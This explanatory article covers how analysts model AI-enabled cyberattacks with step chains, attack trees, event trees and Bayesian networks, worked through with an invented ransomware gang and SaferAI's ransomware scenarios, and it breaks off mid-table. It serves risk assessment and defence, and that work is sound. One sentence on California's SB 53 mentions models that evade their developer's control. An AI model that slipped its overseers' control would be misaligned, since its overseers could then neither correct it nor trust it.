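# Bayesian network and attack-tree models of AI-enabled attack pathways

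## Breaking an attack into steps and multiplying their probabilities

Analysts use Bayesian network and attack-tree models to estimate how much harm people could do with the help of artificial intelligence, chiefly through cyberattacks and biological attacks. They split an attack into the steps an attacker has to complete, estimate how likely each one is, and use a diagram, either an attack tree or a Bayesian network, to combine the estimates into a probability of success or an amount of harm. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long studied accidents with similar methods, but their application to AI is recent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattack built at the research organisation SaferAI and describes its procedure as one of the first of its kind.

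Such a model starts from a scenario that specifies a type of attacker, a type of victim and a method. "Hackers use AI" is too vague to put a number on, but an analyst can look up past cases of a criminal gang breaking into a small company's network and holding its files to ransom. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) counts 560 combinations of attacker, target and method from standard lists for cyberattacks alone, so the SaferAI team modelled nine. They favoured attacks with a long record, and they concede that this biases the selection against attacks that AI might make possible for the first time.

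### The chain rule

Within a scenario the analyst writes out a step chain, an ordered list of things the attacker must achieve, all of them necessary. For the ransom gang, three steps will do:

1. get into the company's network;
2. gain an administrator's control over it;
3. encrypt the company's files before anyone intervenes.

Suppose half of all attempts get in, 40% of those gain control, and half of those that gain control end with the files encrypted. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 get in, 200 gain control and 100 succeed. The probability of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

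The second and third of those numbers are conditional probabilities. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of the cases with A that also have B:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

In the example, 200 attempts out of 1,000 both get in and gain control, and 500 get in, so the conditional probability is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying both sides by P(A), and then doing the same for a third event, gives the chain rule:

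P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

In a longer chain, the probability of each new step is likewise conditional on success in all the earlier ones. This multiplication rule is an identity that holds for any events in any order, so an objection to a step model has to concern its numbers or its list of steps.

Two steps, A and B, are independent if success in one does not change the probability of success in the other, that is, if P(B | A) = P(B). An analyst can then estimate each probability separately and multiply them. Attack steps are seldom independent, however. A company careless enough to let the gang into its network is probably careless about security inside it too, so the gang can take control more easily there than in a network picked at random. An analyst who multiplies the probability of entry by the probability of taking control of a random network will therefore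 underestimate the chance that the gang does both.

In the SaferAI cyber models, experts gave the probability of each step on the condition only that the step just before it had succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that leaving out the earlier steps does not change the overall probability, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether. That is right for the ransom gang, which cannot control a network without first getting into it, so success at one step implies success at all the steps before it. The argument is weaker when a step can succeed even if an earlier one failed. For example, a gang may write excellent malicious software without ever finding a way in, so knowing that the software works gives no information about whether the gang got in. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) conditions each probability on success in every prior phase.

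A chain like this also treats every step as either a success or a failure, so it can't represent partial success, such as mapping only part of a network. It leaves out tricks that improve the gang's chances but aren't strictly necessary. Murray and colleagues accept both limitations to reduce the number of values that experts must supply. Real attackers often have several routes to the same step, which the diagrams represent with AND and OR gates.

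### From one attempt to a year of harm

The probability that an attempt succeeds is only one part of a risk. A widely used definition, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's work of 1981, has three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. For deliberate attacks the SaferAI researchers turn this into a product of four factors:

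expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. If 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, a tenth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected harm is 50 × 20 × 0.10 × $200,000, or $20 million. Anterola and colleagues use the same equation but combine the first two factors into a single volume of attacks. The SaferAI team keeps them separate because AI could affect the first by drawing new people into crime and the second by letting existing criminals work faster.

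The $20 million is a baseline, the estimated risk when attackers have no useful help from AI. Uplift is the change from this baseline that AI causes, and it can come through any of the four factors. Suppose that an AI system writes code for people who could not write their own, so 25 more gangs form. The system also automates the search for vulnerable companies, so each gang makes 30 attempts instead of 20. It guides intruders through unfamiliar networks, which raises the second step of the chain from 0.4 to 0.6 and the probability of success from 0.10 to 0.15. Finally, it reads the stolen files to work out how much each victim can pay.

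| Factor | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 75 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of success | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | about $101 million |

Expected harm is now five times what it was, although no factor has risen by more than half. A test that measured only the chance of a single attack succeeding would have shown a 50% increase and missed most of the uplift. These numbers are invented, but across the nine scenarios SaferAI modelled, Murray and colleagues likewise found that all four factors contributed to the increase and no single one drove it. They call it efficacy uplift when attempts succeed more often, volume uplift when there are more attempts, and target uplift when attackers can take on larger and better-defended victims.

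In the cyber models, the baseline is a world in which any AI that attackers have is too weak to solve even the easiest of the test problems used to measure capability. The team estimated its values from crime statistics for the two or three years before their study, when few attackers used AI much. As more criminals use AI, new statistics will include the effects of AI uplift, so the baseline will have to be reconstructed without fresh data to check it against.

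### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do, as the type most commonly adopted in developers' safety frameworks. Risk thresholds instead limit how much harm people should expect from a model. The cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compare illustrate the difference. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to an outcome, "additional expected harm at severe scale", but doesn't quantify it. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.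 Safety frameworks rarely include numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for fully quantitative risk tolerance because none of its specific risks came with a probability.

Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation rule that failures which prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler et al. argue for similar limits on AI because harm is what society cares about, and because a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize whatever risk its newest product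 poses. They also acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and that a company judged by its own estimates has a reason to produce low ones.

Under their compromise, regulators or companies would set a limit on risk, use a step-by-step model to find the capability at which risk would pass the limit, and then test AI systems for that capability. In the ransom example, suppose the limit is $30 million a year and, for simplicity, that AI affects only the second step. Expected harm reaches $30 million when the probability of success reaches 0.15, which happens when the probability of the second step reaches 0.6. The capability threshold is then whatever test result leads experts to believe that gangs with this AI would gain control of 60% of the networks they enter. That expert judgement is still uncertain, but other people can see it and dispute it. Murray and colleagues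 advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, and they publish them largely so that experts can find where they disagree.

European and Californian rules both allow this kind of calculation but do not strictly require it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the EU's code as a voluntary tool to help developers meet their duties under the AI Act, and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Under the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The chapter's glossary defines systemic risk modelling as a structured process "aimed at specifying pathways" by which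 a risk might materialise, and a chain of attack steps fits that definition. But an estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". The tiers developers use to judge whether a risk is acceptable must normally be based on model capabilities, and risk estimates are an optional addition.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), enacted that September, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they set thresholds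 for capabilities that could pose such a risk. Connecting those capabilities to harm on that scale requires a risk model, and the bill leaves developers to choose which one to use.

The bill's definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from other sources, which in effect subtracts the baseline. On a plain reading, the part about cyberattacks doesn't cover the ransom gang, because its human members direct the AI, although the part about weapons does cover help given to people. A model of AI-assisted crime may therefore include much harm that falls outside the bill's definition.

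### Chance and ignorance

Every number so far has been a single value, but each is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance in the world, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. Suppose we knew that each ransom attempt had a 10% chance of success. With 1,000 separate attempts a year, the number of successes would still vary, falling between roughly 80 and 120 in about 95 years out of 100. The second is ignorance of the true probability, or epistemic uncertainty. If experts cannot tell whether the rate is 5% or 20%, the expected count could be 50 or 200. More research can reduce only this second kind of uncertainty.

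For common crimes, ignorance is usually a larger problem than chance, which largely averages out over thousands of attempts. For rare attacks, chance makes ignorance harder to reduce. If a catastrophic attack has a 1% probability each year, ten years will pass without one about 90% of the time. At 5%, this will still happen about 60% of the time, so a decade without an attack is only weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 5%. Touzet and colleagues regard ignorance as the dominant kind of uncertainty about AI in general, because the historical record is short, outsiders have limited access to the systems, and even the developers cannot fully explain how their models work.

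The SaferAI models use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from the range that an expert considers plausible, calculates the expected harm, and repeats the process many times. Murray and colleagues state in their methodology paper that all the spread in the results comes from uncertainty about the inputs rather than from chance. The output can then support a claim such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Expected damage is an average, so the damage in a particular year could be far lower or higher. Murray and colleagues add that the method probably understates total risk where a few extreme events account for much of the harm, and they would model such events separately.

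The omission matters most when a model's output is compared with the Californian definition. A yearly total of $1 billion could consist of 5,000 ransom attacks at $200,000 each, all far below the statute's threshold for a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues compare their annual totals with the $1 billion figure and acknowledge the mismatch. To estimate the probability of a single billion-dollar incident, an analyst would need to know how much harm varies between successful attacks, which cannot be determined from the average harm per success.

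## Attack trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

### Attack trees

The ransom gang has to get into the company's network, and it may have several ways to do so. An attack tree can show these alternatives, which a plain list of steps can't. The attacker's goal is at the top, each node below it is a smaller goal that helps achieve the one above, and the lowest nodes, the leaves, are single actions that the analyst doesn't split further. Gates join the nodes. An OR gate means any one of the nodes below it is enough, and an AND gate means the attacker needs all of them.

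Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the method to programmers with the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or have the safe installed badly so that it is easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so an AND gate joins those two leaves.

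The analyst gives each leaf a value and works upward. If the values are costs, an OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND gate takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. If the owner pays this person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to threaten the person instead. An analyst who considered only bribery would overestimate the increase as $60,000 rather than $40,000.

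Attack trees descend from the fault trees of safety engineering (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, 2022). A fault tree starts from an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backward through AND and OR gates to the component failures and human errors that could combine to cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Attack trees use the same gates, but attackers look for the cheapest way in, while components don't choose how they fail. Schneier therefore insists that analysts combine the tree with knowledge of the attacker, since organised criminals will resort to bribery or blackmail but bored students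 seldom will.

### The arithmetic of gates

When the values are probabilities, an AND gate multiplies them, with each probability conditional on success at the nodes already counted. For an OR gate with two routes that succeed with probabilities p and q, it is easier to start from failure. The attacker fails only if both routes fail, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q) if the routes are independent. The probability of success is therefore

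P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

This formula also assumes that the attacker tries both routes. Real attackers may have time or opportunity for only one, so Murray and colleagues add a third gate, CHOICE, for cases in which any route would be enough but the attacker can attempt just one. If the attacker takes the first route with probability w and the second otherwise, the probability of success is wp + (1 − w)q. An attacker who always knows the better route succeeds with probability max(p, q).

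Here is a small tree for the ransom gang, with invented numbers:

- Hold the company's files to ransom (AND)
  - Get into the network (OR)
    - Use an employee's password (AND)
      - Trick the employee into revealing it: 0.5
      - Log in with it: 0.75
    - Exploit an unpatched server: 0.2
  - Gain an administrator's control: 0.4
  - Encrypt the files before anyone intervenes: 0.5

The password route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. At least one of the two routes succeeds with probability 1 − 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, the same as in the plain chain. If the OR gate is really a CHOICE gate, the probability falls to 7.5% for a gang that always uses the password route, and to a little under 6% for one that picks a route by tossing a coin. The leaves are the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from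 an assumption about the gang's behaviour, which an analyst can easily make without noticing by drawing the wrong gate.

The tree's result can be similarly ambiguous, because it could be the success probability of the single most likely attack or the probability that at least one attack works. In one of Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues' examples, a thief can get a PIN code by stealing a notebook, with probability 0.07, or by a cryptographic attack whose two steps have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. The most likely attack is the theft, at 0.07, while the probability that at least one attack works, if the thief tries both, is about 0.079. The two figures are close because one route is much better than the other. With ten routes at 0.07 each, the most likely attack would still have a probability of 0.07, but the chance that at least one worked would be 52%.

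AND and OR gates do not specify an order, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also use a sequential AND gate for steps that work only in a given order. In their example, a pickpocket who relies on luck must already be walking beside the victim when a traffic accident provides the distraction.

### When two branches share a leaf

Working upward from the leaves gives the right answer only if each leaf belongs to a single branch. Suppose one administrator's password would both let the gang into the network and give it control there. Without the password, the gang needs one software flaw to get in and another to gain control. It obtains the password 30% of the time, each flaw works 20% of the time, and these events are independent.

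Each of the two steps then has an OR gate with a value of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the AND gate above them gives 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.19. This is wrong, because a gang that has the password completes both steps at once. The correct method treats the two cases separately. The gang has the password with probability 0.3, and success is then certain. Without the password, the gang needs both flaws, and the probability of having both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04, or about 0.33, so the simple calculation was more than 40% too low.

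The simple calculation can also overstate the chance of success. Suppose a gang needs the same password for two alternative routes, obtains it half the time, and each route then works half the time. The simple calculation gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.44. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.38, because both routes fail together without the password. The simple calculation can also get costs wrong. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a tree in which a single action costing 2 satisfies both branches of an AND gate. The simple calculation counts that action twice and puts the cheapest attack at 4 instead of 2.

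Calculating each case separately always works, but every shared leaf doubles the number of cases, so 20 shared leaves produce more than a million. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues merge duplicate cases into a more compact diagram, which usually keeps the calculation manageable. They also prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every large tree is unlikely to exist. Some quantities, such as the least skill an attack requires, are easy to calculate even with shared leaves. An OR gate takes the skill level of its easiest child and an AND gate takes that of its hardest, and counting the same leaf twice changes neither result.

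Shared leaves also limit the reuse of attack trees, which Schneier saw as one of their advantages. He suggested that someone modelling a whole computer system could take the finished tree for an email encryption program and insert only the value at its top. For probabilities, this is safe if the borrowed tree has no leaf in common with the rest of the model. But a keystroke logger, one of the leaves in Schneier's encryption tree, would also help an attacker reach many other goals on the same computer, so the rest of the model may share that leaf.

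### Event trees

An attack tree stops when the attacker reaches the goal, whereas an event tree starts with an event and branches forward at each later success, failure or choice. Nuclear engineers start with an event such as a loss of coolant and ask in turn whether each safety system works. Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree for AI that begins with the release of a model able to devise convincing phishing schemes (deceptive messages sent to obtain passwords or money). The later branches depend on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

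For the ransom gang, an event tree could begin when the files have been encrypted:

| Do the backups work? | Does the company pay? | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No need | 0.6 | $50,000 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | $350,000 |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | $500,000 |

The average loss is $200,000, the same as the harm per success in the earlier example. The tree also shows how the losses vary, with one successful attack in five costing the victim $500,000.

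Engineers often combine the two diagrams. Touzet and colleagues describe models in which an event tree sets out the sequence of an accident and fault trees give the probability that each safety system fails. In a bow-tie diagram, a fault tree on the left leads to a central event and an event tree on the right leads away from it. The attack tree and the table above would form a bow-tie with the encryption of the files as the central event.

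Event trees handle dependence well, because the probability at each branch is conditional on the entire path that leads to it. But this makes them large. A tree of ten yes-or-no questions, each asked on every path, has 1,024 endings and needs 1,023 branch probabilities. The US Department of Homeland Security nevertheless chose an event tree for its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment.

### Kill chains and ATT&CK

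Security professionals also use standard lists of what attackers do. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to action on the attacker's objective. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (their aims) and techniques (how they pursue them). The version that Murray and colleagues used has 14 tactics, including initial access, privilege escalation, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and impact.

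These lists are vocabularies for describing attacks. They have no gates or probabilities, and ATT&CK isn't a sequence. MITRE displays the tactics from left to right in roughly the expected order, but Murray and colleagues point out that attackers may follow a different order, repeat tactics or skip some. An analyst who wants to turn the catalogue into a step chain must therefore first decide which tactics the attack requires. If each tactic is given a probability of 0.9, multiplying all 14 gives 0.23, while multiplying only six gives 0.53.

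Murray and colleagues considered attack trees for their cyber models but decided against them because a detailed tree describes one network, and they wanted to describe thousands of different companies. They also had little data on specific network set-ups, and experts could not have supplied all the conditional probabilities that such trees would require. Instead, they used ATT&CK tactics as the steps and added gates only where it helped to divide a tactic into techniques. This makes the model more general but less detailed. For example, a single probability for "lateral movement" averages over networks where it is trivial and others where it is nearly impossible.

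### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network drops the tree shape altogether. It is a graph without loops in which each variable has a probability table that depends on the variables pointing to it, its parents. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method as a general language for reasoning with probabilities. The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

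P(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × ... × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This is the chain rule with some of the conditions removed. A variable's table needs to include only its parents, because once their values are known, the other earlier variables don't change its probabilities. Leaving out an arrow is therefore an assumption about the world that can be false.

The ransom example can be drawn as a network of four nodes: security, entry, control and encryption. In this example, half of companies have weak security and half have strong. Arrows run from security to both entry and control, because weak security helps the gang with both. Arrows also run from entry to control and from control to encryption.

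| Variable | Values of its parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Security is weak | (no parents) | 0.5 |
| Gang gets in | Weak security | 0.8 |
| Gang gets in | Strong security | 0.2 |
| Gang gains control | In, weak security | 0.45 |
| Gang gains control | In, strong security | 0.2 |
| Gang gains control | Not in, either kind of security | 0 |
| Gang encrypts the files | In control | 0.5 |
| Gang encrypts the files | Not in control | 0 |

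If the gang makes one attempt on each of 1,000 companies, it gets into 400 of the 500 with weak security and 100 of the 500 with strong security. It gains control of 180 of the companies with weak security and 20 of those with strong security, and it encrypts the files of half of these 200. As before, 50% of all attempts get in, 40% of those gain control, and 10% of all attempts succeed.

An analyst can also use the network to answer questions that the chain could not. Suppose an investigator finds the gang inside a company's network but knows nothing else. Of the 500 companies the gang got into, 400 have weak security, so the probability of weak security rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability that the files end up encrypted rises from 0.10 to 0.20. In this process, called belief updating, one piece of evidence changes the estimates for both its possible causes and its possible effects. If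 the investigator then learns that the gang has gained control, the probability of weak security rises to 0.9, because 180 of the 200 companies where this happened have weak security.

Not every Bayesian network supports this kind of reasoning. Murray and colleagues drew their ransomware model as a network but included only the probabilities needed to calculate how likely the whole attack is to succeed, so it cannot be used to calculate how likely one tactic is to succeed given that another has.

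Pearl's later work separates observing an event from causing it, and the difference matters for tests of AI systems. Suppose a company hires testers and places them inside a network picked at random. Their presence is not evidence of weak security, because the company put them there. They will gain control with probability 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.325, whereas gangs that broke in on their own gain control with probability 0.4. An analyst who multiplied the 0.5 probability of entry by the testers' 0.325 would estimate that 16% of attempts gain control, when the true figure is 20%. A test that starts an AI agent inside a simulated network measures something closer to the testers' result.

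### Large tables and the noisy-OR shortcut

The table for control has four rows because control has two parents with two values each. A node with n yes-or-no parents has a table with 2ⁿ rows, so five parents require 32 probabilities and ten require 1,024, which is more than most experts would have the patience to estimate. Five parents with three values each require 243 rows.

The noisy-OR shortcut replaces the table with one probability per parent. It assumes that each parent that is present can produce the effect by itself with that probability, independently of the others, so the effect fails to occur only if every present parent fails to produce it. Suppose an attacker can reach a server from three other machines, by routes that succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An attacker who controls all three machines reaches the server with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.72. With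 only the first two, the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. An analyst can fill in all eight rows of the table from three estimates, and ten parents need ten estimates instead of 1,024.

Noisy-OR makes the same assumption of independence as the OR gate. If the three routes all depend on one piece of software that the company has just repaired, they will fail together, and noisy-OR will overstate the attacker's chances. It also cannot represent two conditions that achieve nothing separately but succeed in combination. The analyst needs an AND gate or a full table for those.

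### Bayesian attack graphs

Network security researchers combined these ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. An attack graph shows which weaknesses in a particular computer network an attacker could exploit from each position, and what access each successful exploit would give. A Bayesian attack graph adds probabilities. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) defines it as a directed graph with a local probability for each node. The analyst uses these probabilities to construct the tables of a Bayesian network.

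*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) reviews the method's early history. The first researchers to use it wanted to infer from signs of an ongoing intrusion what an attacker had probably already reached and could reach next. Others worked out how to fill in the probability tables when several weaknesses lead to the same machine, and a later group used the graphs to choose countermeasures. Muñoz-González and colleagues use an AND table where the attacker needs every precondition and noisy-OR where one is enough. To keep the graph free of loops, they assume that attackers never lose access they have gained.

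Even with small tables, listing every combination of values for a graph of 40 yes-or-no nodes would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this with an exact method that works on groups of connected nodes and handled graphs of hundreds of nodes. For larger graphs, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, tested approximate methods on artificial examples with thousands of nodes and found their accuracy acceptable. The models of AI risk so far are much smaller, and the difficulty with them is finding believable numbers.

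The probabilities used in network security models were already a weak point. Analysts commonly derive them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which grades the severity of software weaknesses. In their 2015 paper, Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that severity isn't the probability of a successful attack, and prefer the part of the score that measures how hard a weakness is to exploit. They also assume that all attackers have the same skill, that success against one machine doesn't make a similar machine easier to attack, and that nobody uses deception or previously unknown weaknesses. These assumptions are tolerable for ranking the weak points of a single network, but a model of AI uplift can't keep all of them, since AI may help attackers by improving their skill, writing deceptive messages and finding unknown weaknesses.

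The estimates in an attack graph depend on what its first node represents. Some researchers had used that node for the attacker's capability or intent and given it a probability below 1. In an example from Muñoz-González and colleagues, evidence that the attacker had compromised one machine then raised the estimated probability of compromise for every other machine, including one on a separate path. They call this misleading, because nothing indicated that the attacker had taken the other path, and they fix the first node at 1. They are right if the node represents only the attacker's access to their own computer. But if analysts are unsure how skilled the attacker is, a success on any machine is evidence of skill and should raise the estimates for all the others.

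### The Berkeley phishing network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to set limits on AI risk. They object that developers' cyber thresholds treat a model as either safe or dangerous and rely on undefined words such as "meaningful". They would prefer a network whose final node gives probabilities for several levels of risk, up to "intolerable", with the probabilities changing as new evidence arrives. Users could trace an intolerable outcome back to its most likely causes, vary one input at a time to find which matters most, or enter the capabilities of a hypothetical future model.

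Jackson and colleagues prefer such networks to coloured risk charts, which depend on subjective labels, and to fault trees, whose fixed structure makes updating difficult. They also prefer them to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data. This last contrast is doubtful, because Murray and colleagues ran Monte Carlo simulations inside a Bayesian network, using ranges supplied by experts. A network can combine test results, crime figures and expert opinion in one calculation, but it will produce a probability even if those inputs are poor.

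Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method by narrowing a broad threshold, that AI must not let attackers' methods outpace defence, to phishing. In their network, factors that help the attacker, such as "AI Linguistic Mastery", and defences, such as "Technical Email Filtering", jointly determine whether an employee opens a malicious email. Another variable, how much AI increases the volume of phishing, has four possible states instead of two. Their evidence includes a 2024 experiment in which largely automated, personalised messages persuaded 54% of recipients to click. This matched the rate for human experts, and the rate for ordinary phishing messages was 12%. In the same study, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

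A rough calculation with these figures shows why the defensive nodes matter. If every message had to pass a filter this accurate, and 54% of those that got through succeeded, about 1.5% of all messages would lead to a click. If half of companies had the filter and the rest had none, about 28% would. The click rate therefore depends much more on how many companies use the filter than on its exact accuracy. Messages that get past a filter may also be the most likely to deceive people, in which case more than 54% of them would succeed. The network can include that conditional probability, but the experiment did not measure it.

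Jackson and colleagues propose five tests for such a network, adapted from a framework for validating Bayesian networks by Pitchforth and Mengersen:

- Nomological validity: do the nodes and arrows agree with established models of cyberattack?
- Face validity: do experts think that the network represents what it is meant to represent?
- Content validity: does it cover all the important variables?
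- Concurrent validity: do its results agree with other measures of risk, such as exercises in which hired specialists attack a system?
- Predictive validity: given the earlier data, does it predict new incidents?

The first four tests compare the network with people's opinions, existing models or substitute measures, all of which may share its mistakes. Only the last compares it with actual attacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest using AI-assisted hacking campaigns from 2025 for this, but anyone who builds a network now already knows about those campaigns. A single incident also can't refute a model that gave it a 5% chance. A convincing test would need many predictions recorded in advance, and serious attacks are too rare to check them quickly.

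The white paper lists other limits. A network of two-valued nodes, like a plain chain, does not represent partial success. Both its structure and its numbers need regular updates, or the network will become obsolete. Experts disagree about threats that have not yet appeared, and reports from security companies may exaggerate the dangers their products address. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk society should accept.

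Another limit of Bayesian networks is that they cannot contain loops. Better phishing leads companies to install better filters, which lead criminals to change their messages, but an arrow from filters back to phishing would create a loop. Analysts can get around this by giving each variable a separate copy for every month or year, so that this year's filters affect next year's phishing, but each copy adds more tables to fill. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which diagram suits which kind of AI risk, and warn that when two groups model the same attack with different diagrams, comparing their answers is itself a problem.

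The most immediate obstacle is filling in the probability tables. In the phishing study, Jackson and colleagues identify kinds of evidence that could inform each node, such as tests of AI models and surveys of criminal markets, but conclude that there is not yet a standard method for turning an AI system's test results into a probability.

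## A ransomware model worked through, step by step

The ransom gang in the earlier examples was imaginary. SaferAI's cyber report of December 2025 models a more realistic one and gives reasons for almost every number, so a reader can follow the calculation from crime statistics to a yearly total in dollars. It uses a six-step method that Murray and colleagues designed for AI risks in general:

1. Choose the attack scenarios.
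2. Divide each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline.
4. Choose risk indicators, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI systems).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

Human experts carried out the fifth step only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the SaferAI team used a language model to simulate the experts.

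### The nine scenarios

The team classified attackers on the research organisation RAND's scale, which runs from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). It sorted targets into four groups by how attackers would reach them and why. It then paired attackers and targets with methods of attack and removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists sabotaging a power grid.

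| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, lone amateur | Deceptive emails that redirect invoice payments | Small and medium companies |
| OC2, one to three people | Data theft with purchased passwords, then extortion | Small and medium organisations with sensitive data |
| OC2, one to three people | Theft of passwords for sale to other criminals | Small and medium companies |
| OC3, gang of about ten | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
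| OC3, gang of about ten | Ransomware | Small company |
| OC3, gang of about ten | Ransomware | Large company |
| OC4, leading state-level unit | Sabotage of electricity supply | Regional utility |
| OC4, leading state-level unit | Sabotage of electricity supply | Multi-state utility |
| OC5, top state unit | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Weapons manufacturer |

The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios, because the team wanted to see whether AI would help attackers move on to larger targets. The team also left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference, so the nine scenarios can't show how much of cybercrime AI affects.

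In the small-company scenario, the gang has about $1 million in resources and rents its ransomware from a larger criminal group, which takes roughly a fifth of each ransom. Its victims have 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The gang enters through a known but unpatched flaw in an internet-connected system. It copies the company's data before encrypting it, so it can threaten to publish the data even if the company has backups, a tactic called double extortion.

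### From 14 tactics to nine probabilities

The team started from the 14 ATT&CK tactics rather than a tree of one company's network, and kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. That rule excluded persistence, which means keeping long-term access to a system. Gangs often do this but no longer have to, because the average time they spend inside a network before striking fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than one day in 2023. The team also excluded defence evasion and credential access, because the probabilities of other steps already reflect how well the gang hides and whether it can steal passwords.

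Of the 11 tactics that remain, reconnaissance and resource development each have a probability of 100%. A company can't stop outsiders from scanning its public systems or buying tools elsewhere. More importantly, the model counts an attempt only once the gang has found a vulnerable company and tries to break in. Failing to find one reduces the number of attempts, which is a separate factor in the model. Since the probability of reconnaissance can't rise above 100%, any benefit from AI-improved reconnaissance has to appear as more attempts or greater success in later steps.

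The baseline values for the other nine steps are:

| Step | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Most likely value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 25–90% | 60% | 60% |
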